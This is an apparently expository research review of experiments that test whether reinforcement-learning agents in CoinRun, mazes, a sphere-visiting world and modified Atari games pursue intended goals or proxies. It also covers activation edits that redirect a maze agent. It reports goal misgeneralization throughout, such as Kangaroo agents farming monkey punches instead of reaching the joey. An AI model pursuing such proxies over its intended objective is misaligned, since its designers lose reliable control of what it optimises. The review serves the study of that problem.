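| Test | "Reach the end wall" | "Get as far right as possible" | "Keep moving right, and jump when blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permeable end wall | Stops at the wall or comes back | Goes through | Goes through |
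| Mirrored level, with the start on the right and the end wall on the left | Walks left to the wall | Stays near the start | Stays near the start, pushing right |
| High barrier, with the only way round leading left at first | Walks left, gets round and goes on to the wall | Walks left, gets round and goes on | Stays at the barrier, jumping |

Only the barrier would distinguish the goal "get as far right as possible" from the rule "keep moving right", as in the room whose exit was always to the east. If the agent walked left, climbed over by another route and then continued right, the rule would be wrong.

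An agent that stayed at the barrier might only lack the ability to get round it, since levels that run from left to right give it little practice in walking left. Armstrong and colleagues have some evidence that an agent can learn to turn back with a little more training. Their method, ACE, used images from the new levels to form two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, and a person chose the one that matched getting the coin. After 100,000 further steps of training with that hypothesis as its reward, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It also went back for the coin where the standard agent had kept jumping at the wall. The experimenters could give a "move right" agent similar practice in turning back, then test it on barriers of a different shape.

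### What changes when the outcome is guaranteed

The strongest argument for describing these agents by their goals comes from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They test whether an agent intends an outcome by asking whether it would still act the same way if that outcome were going to happen anyway. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

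This suggests a way to infer intentions from behaviour without knowing the agent's utility function. Experimenters fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. If it does, the outcome was at least part of the reason for its original behaviour. (The full definition also looks for the smallest set of outcomes that produces the change, so that side effects don't count.)

Ward and colleagues apply the idea to two CoinRun agents, one trained with the coin always at the end of the level and one trained with coins in varied positions. When the coin is somewhere else, the first agent still goes to the end of the level, while the second changes its route to get the coin, so they conclude that only the second intended to get it. The first agent reliably collected coins in training, but on this account that was a side effect of going right, like the damage to Alice's car.

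This improves on fitting a goal to past behaviour because it connects the goal to an experiment that could count against it. The application to CoinRun is less convincing. Ward and colleagues say the earlier experiment placed the coin directly in front of the agent, but Langosco and colleagues placed it at random. A coin directly in front would be a bad test, because an agent moving right would probably run into it whatever its target was, and the level would then end. To guarantee the outcome, experimenters would have to give the agent the coin and let the level continue. An agent with no memory could respond to this only if the screen showed that it had the coin.

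The test also shows only what the first agent did not intend. To find out whether it intended to reach the end, the experimenters would have to guarantee that outcome, for example by starting the character there. The level in which Armstrong and colleagues' agent did nothing but jump at the right-hand wall comes close to this, since the agent had already reached the end. The jumping does not settle whether the agent was following a rule, because an agent with nothing left to gain has no reason to stop jumping either.

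Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition is very broad, since anything that adapts when an outcome is fixed can count as having an intention. A program with the rule "go to the coin if there is one on the screen, and otherwise go right" could qualify. They prove that their behavioural test agrees with what an agent intends according to its own beliefs and utilities if the agent makes the best possible choice after every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. An agent that stops functioning when the contrast changes does not meet those conditions.

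### An agent that copies its partner

In CoinRun, the proposed target is a direction, which is especially easy to restate as a rule, so a moving target is a better test. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each world has a correct cyclic order, which the agent isn't told. The agent gains a point for entering the next correct sphere and loses one for entering a wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right, because the agent may go round the cycle in either direction.

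During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order. The partner disappeared at unpredictable times, so the agent had to remember what it had seen. The team also trained the network to predict the partner's position, and agents without this extra training failed to solve even part of the task. This gives some reason, before any test, to expect the agent to pay close attention to the partner.

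Shah and colleagues replaced the helpful partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent skilfully followed this partner around obstacles, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy. Its observations included the reward it had just received, so it had the information to detect the problem.

The intended goal, visiting the spheres in the rewarded order, predicts that a capable agent will stop following its partner after a few penalties. "Follow the partner" correctly predicts that it will continue, but so does the rule "step towards the partner". The obstacles do little to distinguish the two, because the partner finds a way round and the agent can copy its route.

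The team reports that the agent could not solve the task when the partner was absent for the whole episode, so it may have kept following because it had learned no other way to find the order. Even so, an agent that was seeking points and understood the penalties would have done better by standing still. In a simpler training environment, without obstacles or increasing difficulty, agents learned first to follow, then to remember the route, and eventually to work out the order for themselves. The reward was the same in both environments, so we cannot infer from the reward alone whether an agent will depend on its partner.

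In a more informative test, the partner showed a wrong order and then disappeared. In the episode that the team plots, the agent kept visiting the spheres in that wrong order. The target "copy the order the partner showed" predicts this behaviour, whereas "stay close to the partner" gives no reason to visit any sphere after the partner has gone.

| Test | "Visit the spheres in the rewarded order" | "Copy the order the partner showed" | "Step towards the partner" | What happened |
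|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner goes to wrong spheres | Stops following after some penalties | Keeps following | Keeps following | Kept following |
| Partner shows a wrong order, then disappears | Tries other orders | Repeats the wrong order | No definite prediction | Repeated the wrong order |

The goal of copying the order therefore predicts more than the simplest rule does. A rule with memory, such as "go to the partner if it is there, and otherwise go to whichever sphere came next last time", can predict as much. This rule is still short, and it may not differ from the goal at all. An experimenter could separate copying an order from retracing a path by blocking the path between two spheres after the partner had gone. An agent that had learned the order should find another way to the next sphere, whereas one that had learned only the path should get stuck or wander off.

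The same target also predicted the agent's behaviour under many other changes. The agent followed partners through bumpier worlds with more obstacles than it had trained on, and it followed recordings of human players. It could still solve the task by following when half of the partner's movements were random, although it had never trained with this noise. In 1,000 trials where both directions round the cycle were equally good, it always completed the cycle in the direction the partner had shown. This is a wider range of tests than any CoinRun agent has had. But the partner's order was correct in these tests, so the intended goal also predicts success, and only the tests with a misleading partner distinguish the two goals.

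When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they classify as a capability failure. The goal "copy the partner" does not predict where the agent would get stuck, and it predicts failure only if we assume the agent can no longer tell where the partner is. The rule "step towards the partner" has a similar problem. It could mean stepping towards where the partner appears in the flipped view, which would take the agent in the wrong direction, but the training data do not determine how the rule extends to such a view.

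Someone could still defend the claim that the agent had this goal by saying that it was trying to reach a partner it saw in the wrong place. Repeating Shah and colleagues' test with the partner on different sides of the map would check this explanation. If the place where the agent got stuck changed with the partner's position, the agent would still be responding to the partner through the flipped view. If it always got stuck near the top, there would be no reason to mention the partner when explaining the failure.

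## Maze agents: whether one inferred target explains several tests

Another way to test an inferred target is to offer the agent two objects that each resemble it in a different way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes that changed from level to level. They then tested it in mazes that had a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line to get there.

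A natural interpretation is that the agent wants yellow things. If so, it should also choose a yellow gem over a green or blue line. Langosco and colleagues did not test these pairings, and they say that other objectives might explain the behaviour in their experiments.

### A thousand retrained agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and found that the game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the network receives it, which erased the line in about half the levels and the gem in about a fifth. If the two objects vanish independently, and an agent takes the visible object when it can see only one and chooses at random when it can see neither, then an agent with no preference would still reach the gem in about 65% of levels. One that always preferred the gem would reach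 it in about 85%. The original 89% therefore suggests a preference, but it should be compared with 65%, not 50%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler five-by-five maze with no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Reaching either object ended the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

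The researchers measured skill by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident, so to estimate how often this happens, they ran a test with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

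They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. With a green line instead of the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their skill, even though the yellow gem was still there.

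The hypothesis that an agent wants yellow things correctly predicts most choices between the yellow gem and the red line. It fails for the many agents that chose a green line over a yellow gem, and it doesn't explain why a blue line would confuse an agent looking for yellow.

### Yellow as a mixture of red and green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that depends on how the network receives colour. A digital image has three channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue in each pixel. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by detecting brightness in the red channel, the green channel or both, and it gets the same reward each way.

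On a black background, a pure red line is invisible in the green channel, and a pure green line is invisible in the red one. The descriptions then predict:

| Choice | "Wants yellow things" | "Responds to the green channel" | "Responds to the red channel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem or red line | Gem | Gem | Either, unless shape matters |
| Yellow gem or green line | Gem | Either, unless shape matters | Gem |
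| Green line or red line | No definite prediction | Green line | Red line |

The channel account is compatible with an agent choosing a green line over a yellow gem, but it does not fully explain why an agent would consistently prefer the line. Both objects are equally bright in the green channel, so such an agent must also be responding to the line's shape or the gem's extra red.

In the original mazes, the red and green lines did not produce mirror-image results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the patterned backgrounds were the cause, because their colours are unevenly spread across the three colour channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more alike. The difference also disappeared on grey backgrounds, as they had expected, although more agents lost their skill there.

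The black-background agents also had to choose between a red line and a green one. They divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. The agents that preferred red had lost some skill but those that preferred green had not, a difference the channel account does not predict. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may be due to the colours of the maze walls or of the mouse that represents the agent on screen.

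### Predicting one choice from another

With these agents, an experimenter can test directly whether one proxy goal predicts behaviour across different changes. The experimenter can infer which colour channel an agent uses from its choice between a green line and a red line, and then predict how the same agent will choose between a yellow gem and a red line. An agent that relies on green should choose the gem, because it can barely detect the red line. Saying that the agent wants yellow things gives no reason to expect the two choices to be related.

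The two preferences were related across the agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to them and obtained an R² of 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75), so one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. They had expected a closer relationship. Chance differences in the test levels can explain little of the remaining variation, because each preference was measured on 1,000 levels and so has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The relationship may not be linear, or the agents may differ in more than which channel they use.

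One agent, Agent-8894 (named after its random seed), preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned the shape and also favoured green, but gave shape more weight. Someone who knew only that it preferred green to red would have wrongly predicted its choice between the gem and the red line.

The channel account has more trouble explaining agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears in only one channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization. But when they offered 100 such agents a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued each. The two objects are equally bright in the red channel, so agents that relied on red and ignored shape should have had no preference, and agents that had learned the shape should all have chosen the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they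 cannot explain the result. One of these agents also went capably to a blue line when the alternative was green, although its training target contained no blue.

"Responds to the green channel" is still a better description of many of the yellow-line agents than "wants yellow things". But it could describe either a goal or a rule. In a maze of 25 squares without dead ends, an agent with the goal of reaching things that are bright in green would make nearly the same moves as one following the rule "step towards whatever is bright in green". Someone could also say that the agent wants yellow things but takes anything bright in green to be yellow. The experiment helps to identify what attracts the agent, but does little to show whether the agent would take a long way round to get it.

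### Agents that differ only in their seed

Agents trained on yellow lines by the same procedure had preferences that depended on the seed, so an experimenter cannot safely test one agent and predict the others. To find out how unusual an agent could be, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects with 1,000 levels per pair.

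Some of the unusual agents fit the channel account well. Two did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, so these agents were probably ignoring it. Another did worse than random movement whenever both lines had a single colour, but was strongly drawn to purple ones. Only one of the 512 agents was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

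One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. No fixed ranking of colours could produce this cycle, so a strong cycle would count against any single goal defined by colour. But these preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the cycle almost surely a statistical accident.

They used these data mainly to search for outliers, and did not report how well a few pairings predicted the rest. Such a prediction would be a stronger test than the single comparison between two preferences. An experimenter could estimate from three pairings how strongly each agent responds to red, green, blue and shape, then predict its choices in the other eight. A rival description would have to predict those choices using as few numbers per agent.

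### Keys in the inventory display

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in Keys and Chests, where it collects keys in a maze and gets a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

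The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed there instead of opening the remaining chests.

| Situation | "Open chests" | "Hold as many keys as possible" | "Go to anything that looks like a key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| More keys than chests in the maze | Collects the keys it needs | Collects every key | Collects every key |
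| Held keys shown on the screen | Ignores the display | Ignores the display, if it knows what the display means | Tries to reach the displayed keys |

Langosco and colleagues summarise the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Taken literally, this predicts that the agent would collect surplus keys, but not that it would try to reach keys it already had. "Go to anything that looks like a key" predicts both, but doesn't by itself explain why the agent opened any chests.

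A defender of the goal can say that the agent wanted more keys and mistook the display for keys it could collect. This is quite plausible, because keys were scarce and chests plentiful in training, so the agent would usually have used its keys soon after finding them and rarely seen a full display. But the defender infers this mistaken belief from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. To test it, the experimenters could put a picture of a key outside the maze, away from the usual display, and see whether the agent tries to reach it. They could also hide the display, in which case an agent that merely follows the sight of keys should return to the chests.

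The surplus keys resemble a devalued reward, since another key is useless once the agent has enough for every chest. The comparison is loose because the agent would have to count keys and chests to detect this, and it rarely needed to count them in training.

### When the mouse goes to the cheese

In another maze experiment, the proxy was a place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents found misplaced cheese more often, but they still tended to go to the corner until the region was quite large.

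Mini and colleagues studied one of these networks, trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. They focused on mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner, and excluded those with the cheese in its training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 such mazes. Neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes this behaviour well, and "it has both goals" predicts little unless we can also say when each goal applies.

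The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the corner and when it was close to the decision square, measured both in steps and in a straight line. A statistical model with these three distances predicted the agent's choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". This removes a little over a third of the errors. Some errors are unavoidable because the agent chooses its moves partly at random.

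The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most to the model's accuracy, which fell to 75.9% without it. Leaving out either of the other distances lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In an example from the Mini team's earlier account, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another maze it did not make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

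A goal description can include these conditions, but much of its predictive accuracy then comes from them. "Get the cheese if it is near the corner and near you, and otherwise go to the corner" has the form of an input-output rule that chooses between two targets. Knowing the chosen target still helps, because it predicts a route through a maze the agent has never seen, which "go up and right" often does not. Always following one wall would eventually take the mouse to any square, since these mazes contain no loops, but it would also lead the mouse into dead ends.

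### Predictions made before the results

Mini and colleagues recorded their predictions before collecting most of their data, and invited readers to record their own. They worked from shard theory, the hypothesis that training gives an agent several motivations, which are activated by different situations, rather than one fixed objective.

Mini and colleagues' most distinctive prediction was that straight-line distance to the cheese would influence the agent even after accounting for the number of steps. Straight-line distance should not affect an efficient planner, since walking time depends only on the steps, but it might affect an agent whose attraction to cheese depends on how close it looks. The statistical analysis supported the prediction, but not very strongly. They are confident that the number of steps influences the agent and more cautious about straight-line distance. They fitted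 the same statistical model to 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. The effects of steps and of distance to the corner had the expected direction in all 13, while the effect of straight-line distance to the cheese did so in nine, was zero in three and was reversed in one.

The team also expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the decision square was near the corner, because that resembles training. Their first analysis found the opposite, which they said confused them. One reader had given the expected effect only a 35% chance. The reversal was probably caused by correlations between the measurements. In the later paper, the distance from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted the choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese", and the team left it out of the final model.

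The researchers had expected the agent's goals to be some combination of getting cheese and going to the top right, and had dismissed as exceptions the mazes that did not fit. They later called this a mistake. In some mazes the agent goes to neither place, and in one it settles towards the bottom right. An account based on these two goals does not predict where the agent will stop in such mazes.

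Three readers who posted answers gave probabilities of 10%, 10% and 0.5% that the network had a single objective for which it planned. The team found no such objective, so the readers did well on this broadest question. The alternatives, which included several goals activated by context and something "weirder", were harder to score. The readers mostly favoured "weirder", which almost any untidy result could confirm.

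### Moving the target inside the network

If the network tracks the position of the cheese and uses it to choose a route, changing the network's internal signal for that position should send the mouse somewhere else. This intervention provides a causal test of the goal description, which observing ordinary behaviour cannot provide.

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers computed from the input. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels while moving the cheese and found 11 with high values at the cheese's location. They then replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through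 the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information.

Next, the team removed the cheese and set a single number in one channel, channel 55, to a high value at a chosen location. The mouse often went there. To measure the effect, they took the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path to the chosen square and calculated their geometric mean:

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

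In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all reachable squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Placing real cheese on the chosen square gave a still higher value, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

These figures are probabilities per move, not success rates. If each correct move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without error only 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. It could still reach the target after a few wrong turns. The edits worked best near the path to the top right corner and less well farther from it, much as real cheese attracts the mouse less when it is far from the corner.

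The idea that the network tracks the cheese's location and steers the mouse toward it suggested trying to redirect the mouse by changing one number out of 32,768. Someone who thought of the network only as a mapping from screens to moves would have had no reason to expect this to work. Alexander Turner, who led the project, had a hunch that it would, but the team acknowledged in its first account that he had not recorded a prediction beforehand. The team also adjusted the strength of the edits to make them work better.

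A commenter on that account asked why channel 55 should be considered part of the agent's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that one way to redirect the agent's cheese-seeking is to change where it thinks the cheese is. The distinction doesn't affect predictions of the agent's route here, because an agent that wants cheese will go to the square where it believes the cheese is.

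Another edit helps to separate them. The team recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time and head for the top right, but adding it had little effect. If the vector represented how much the agent wanted cheese, we might expect adding it to strengthen the attraction. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector hid the cheese at one location from the agent, and that adding it did nothing because the agent could already see the cheese. If so, a cheese vector from one maze should work in another with cheese in the same place, and it did. In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different moves.

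None of these edits shows that the network plans a route, only that it keeps track of a place that attracts it.

### How often training must separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested agents on three similar tasks in 2025, with much more control over how often training separated the intended goal from the proxy. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of the maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests in which ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and levels that separated the goals had 10 keys and 3 chests.

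With standard training, the agents in the corner and key tasks pursued the proxy unless about 10% of training levels separated it from the intended goal. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement with 2% in CoinRun, so no general percentage makes training safe.

As in CoinRun, an agent that pursues the proxy loses very little average reward when levels where the proxy and the intended goal conflict are rare. The study's proof shows that the agent could therefore learn the proxy, but not that it will, so an engineer cannot use the proof to predict which of the two goals a particular agent will acquire.

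Regret-based training makes the separating levels more frequent because it concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner task, every version tested led to the intended behaviour when 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The most advanced version, which edited levels and calculated the best possible score exactly, did so in all three tasks at every positive percentage tested, down to 0.001%. But when the same method had to estimate the best score from past attempts, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. The agent rarely scores well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how badly it was doing there.

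The study also scored the misgeneralizing agents on the proxy goal, and they scored highly in levels where it conflicted with the intended goal. This is better evidence for a learned target than a low score on the intended goal, because an agent that had merely got lost would do badly on both. The researchers did not attempt a comparison with the best available rule.

For the corner task, they tested a trained agent in 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different squares. As they increased the share of separating levels in training, the agent collected the cheese from more of these squares. At intermediate shares, the agent goes to the cheese in some positions and misses it in others. Someone who tested it with the cheese in only one square could infer either goal, and would then make wrong predictions for much of the maze.

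## Atari agents in simplified versions of their own games

In the maze experiments, researchers changed where the target was or what it looked like. They can also keep the target the same and make the game easier, for example by removing enemies or stopping traffic. An agent that is trying to win, and can cope with the change, should then do at least as well as before. An agent following a rule tied to an incidental feature of the original game may fail when that feature changes, even though the game is easier.

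In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) prefer easier games to harder ones because an agent's lower score in a harder game may be due entirely to the added difficulty. They therefore looked for changes that keep people's scores the same or raise them.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a simple version of table tennis for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. Two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen, and a player wins a point when the other misses the ball. The first to 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. The game's program controls the opponent, moving its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the height of the opponent's paddle.

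Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained Pong agents relied on seeing the opponent. With the opponent hidden, an agent that had been winning easily could no longer even catch the ball. Heat maps of the parts of the screen that affected its choices had not revealed this dependence, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent was watching the ball.

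A second test leaves everything visible and changes only how the opponent moves. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) describe how to make such versions of the games. The games' source code is not public, so they worked out which cells of the console's memory hold each object's position, colour or speed, and overwrote those cells while the game ran. In Pong, two cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting one has no effect, because the game replaces the value at the next step, but overwriting the other moves the paddle. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent freezes after returning the ball until the agent hits it back.

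The goal "return the ball" predicts that the agent will do at least as well against this opponent. The rule "stay level with the opponent" predicts that it will miss. Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with six algorithms:

| Training algorithm | Original Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
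| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Random movement scores about −20.6 in both versions. The rule held for five of the algorithms. The IMPALA agents scored only slightly lower in the simplified version, and the uncertainty ranges of their two scores overlap, so attributing a goal to them described them better. Nobody could have identified them from their original scores, which were lower than those of four other algorithms.

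These are good tests because the researchers had a particular rule in mind and changed the game to expose it. But the rule also predicts where the paddle will go, which the score doesn't measure. An experimenter could test that prediction by freezing the opponent at several heights and checking whether the agent's paddle stops at the same heights.

Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that first compute named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and then choose an action using only those quantities. When they removed the opponent's position from the distances, the agents they trained no longer had the problem. This is further evidence that the opponent's position caused the failure, although it comes from training new agents rather than repairing the old ones.

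### Earlier interventions in Amidar and Breakout

Witty, Lee and colleagues had changed the Atari game Amidar in this way some years earlier, in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In Amidar, the player earns points for travelling along each line segment of a grid for the first time while avoiding five enemies. The researchers wrote their own copy of the game so that they could put a trained agent in situations it could not have met in training and see what it did.

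In one example, they filled in a single segment before the game began, which brought the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell about tenfold. When they filled in between one and four segments, or started the player somewhere else, the agent mostly stood still, and often met an enemy before completing any segment. Saying that the agent has the goal of filling in segments does not predict this. A rule that links familiar screens to familiar moves predicts that something will go wrong, but not that the agent will stand still.

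Witty and colleagues also trained separate agents in each changed version to see how much reward was available. Agents trained with filled segments earned 77% of what the original agent earned in the ordinary game, and those trained with random starting points earned 90%. So the original agent did not fail in these versions because they were harder. But even an agent trained with some of the enemies removed earned only 14%, so we could learn little about the original agent from a low score in that version.

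The agent became less fragile when each training game began with up to 50 random moves, and it scored almost twice as much in the changed versions. Longer training made the agents slightly worse at coping with changes.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that had used heat maps like those in Pong. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. They proposed restating each claim in terms of what the agent has learned to detect and what it does as a result, and then changing the game to test it.

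Atrey and colleagues' best-known example comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A ball that gets through a tunnel in the wall can destroy many bricks from behind, and observers had said that agents learn to aim for one. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the heat map should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened if the tunnel moved left and strengthened if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

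This weakens the heat map as evidence that the agent aims for tunnels, but it doesn't test whether the agent does, because the researchers measured highlighting and not where the ball went. Their Amidar results show that highlighting can stay nearly the same when behaviour changes. They altered the score displayed on the screen, which doesn't affect how the game works, by freezing it, counting it down, resetting it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less, often because it died early, yet the heat maps hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting were between 0.04 and 0.27. To find out whether a Breakout agent aims for tunnels, someone would have to move the tunnel and count how often the ball goes in.

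The altered score is also a clear case of an incidental feature controlling behaviour. Amidar always unfolds in the same way, so an agent can use the score at the edge of the screen to track how far it is through a memorised game. An agent that wanted only to fill segments and stay alive would have no reason to use it.

### Seventeen games and 128 people

Blüml and colleagues extended the Pong test to 32 variations of 17 games. Their agents trained only on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames. All six algorithms did worse on the variations overall. The researchers also recruited people online and kept data from 128 of them. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and one variation for another 15.

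| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stay still, in line | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
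| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Even the IMPALA agents lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games, though their average over all the variations stayed above that of expert human players.

The comparison uses relative change. If A is how far a player's original score exceeds that of random play, and B is the same for the changed game, then:

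change = (B − A) / |A|

For PPO in Pong, A is 18 + 20.6 = 38.6 and B is −15 + 20.6 = 5.6, a change of −85%. People went from −15.2 to −12.2, so their A is 5.4 and their B is 8.4, a change of +55%. Against the frozen opponent, people scored only about three points more than PPO, which had started from a much higher score.

The design also favours people in some ways. They always played the changed version last, after more practice, and the sample instructions for Freeway include the line "All cars are stopped." The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a simplification makes an agent perform worse. Simplifying a game sometimes helped. When a type of flying enemy in StarGunner stood still, the IMPALA agents' score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000, while PPO's fell from 29,000 to 4,000.

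Perhaps the most telling result is from Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The goal "get to the other side" predicts success whenever the traffic is standing still. PPO scored 8 in the version in the table but 39 in another version with stopped cars, labelled "edge" in the study, while IMPALA scored 35 in the first and 11 in the second. The goal therefore fails to predict either agent's behaviour across both versions. But nobody had written down a rule that predicted which agent would do badly in which version, so the result counts against the goal without supporting any particular alternative.

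### When the change removes the proxy

An agent that scores zero in a simplified game may still have a goal, just not the intended one. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. *HackAtari* reports that punching monkeys brought agents 4.5 times the score of reaching the joey, and that this is what they learned to do. When the monkeys are removed, an agent whose goal was to punch them has nothing to pursue, so it scores zero.

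PPO agents that trained from the start in the version without monkeys or coconuts also scored zero. Random play earns nothing there, so these agents probably never came across the reward. When the researchers let the kangaroo start on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, agents learned to reach it. The zeros in the table are therefore consistent with an agent that wanted to punch monkeys, one that repeated memorised moves, and one that had never learned where the joey was.

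An experimenter could separate the first two by leaving one monkey in the game and putting it somewhere unusual. "Punch monkeys" predicts that the agent will go to the monkey, if it can find the way, whereas a memorised routine predicts punches at the usual places. Such tests are becoming easier to build. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch in *JAXtari*, so that experimenters can change things that the console's memory does not hold, such as the position of Kangaroo's ladders. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on a wider range of changes. The agents again mostly performed worse, and rarely better.

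### Blaming perception or ability

Someone who believes these agents are trying to win can reply that the changes damaged their perception or skill and left the goal intact. This is quite plausible in Boxing. If the network no longer detects its own boxer once the boxer is red, it will land few punches, whatever its goal is.

If the reply is right, agents with better information about the objects should cope. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that received simplified pictures of the objects, or lists of their positions, instead of the ordinary screen. None of them lost more than 14 points when the boxer was turned red, but five of the six lost 60 points or more when the two boxers swapped places. Some of the simplified pictures may not have shown which boxer was which, but other agents in the group had labelled positions. Poor perception of colour can explain the result with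 the red boxer but not the result with the swapped boxers. Since these were different agents, their success with the red boxer doesn't show that the ordinary agents had kept their goal.

Witty and colleagues have more direct evidence that an agent failed to recognise its situation. They compared the network's internal activity in the changed games with its activity in training, and the agent did worst where the two differed most. This evidence removes an objection to the claim that the agent has the goal, but it doesn't support that claim, because an input-output rule also predicts trouble on unfamiliar inputs.

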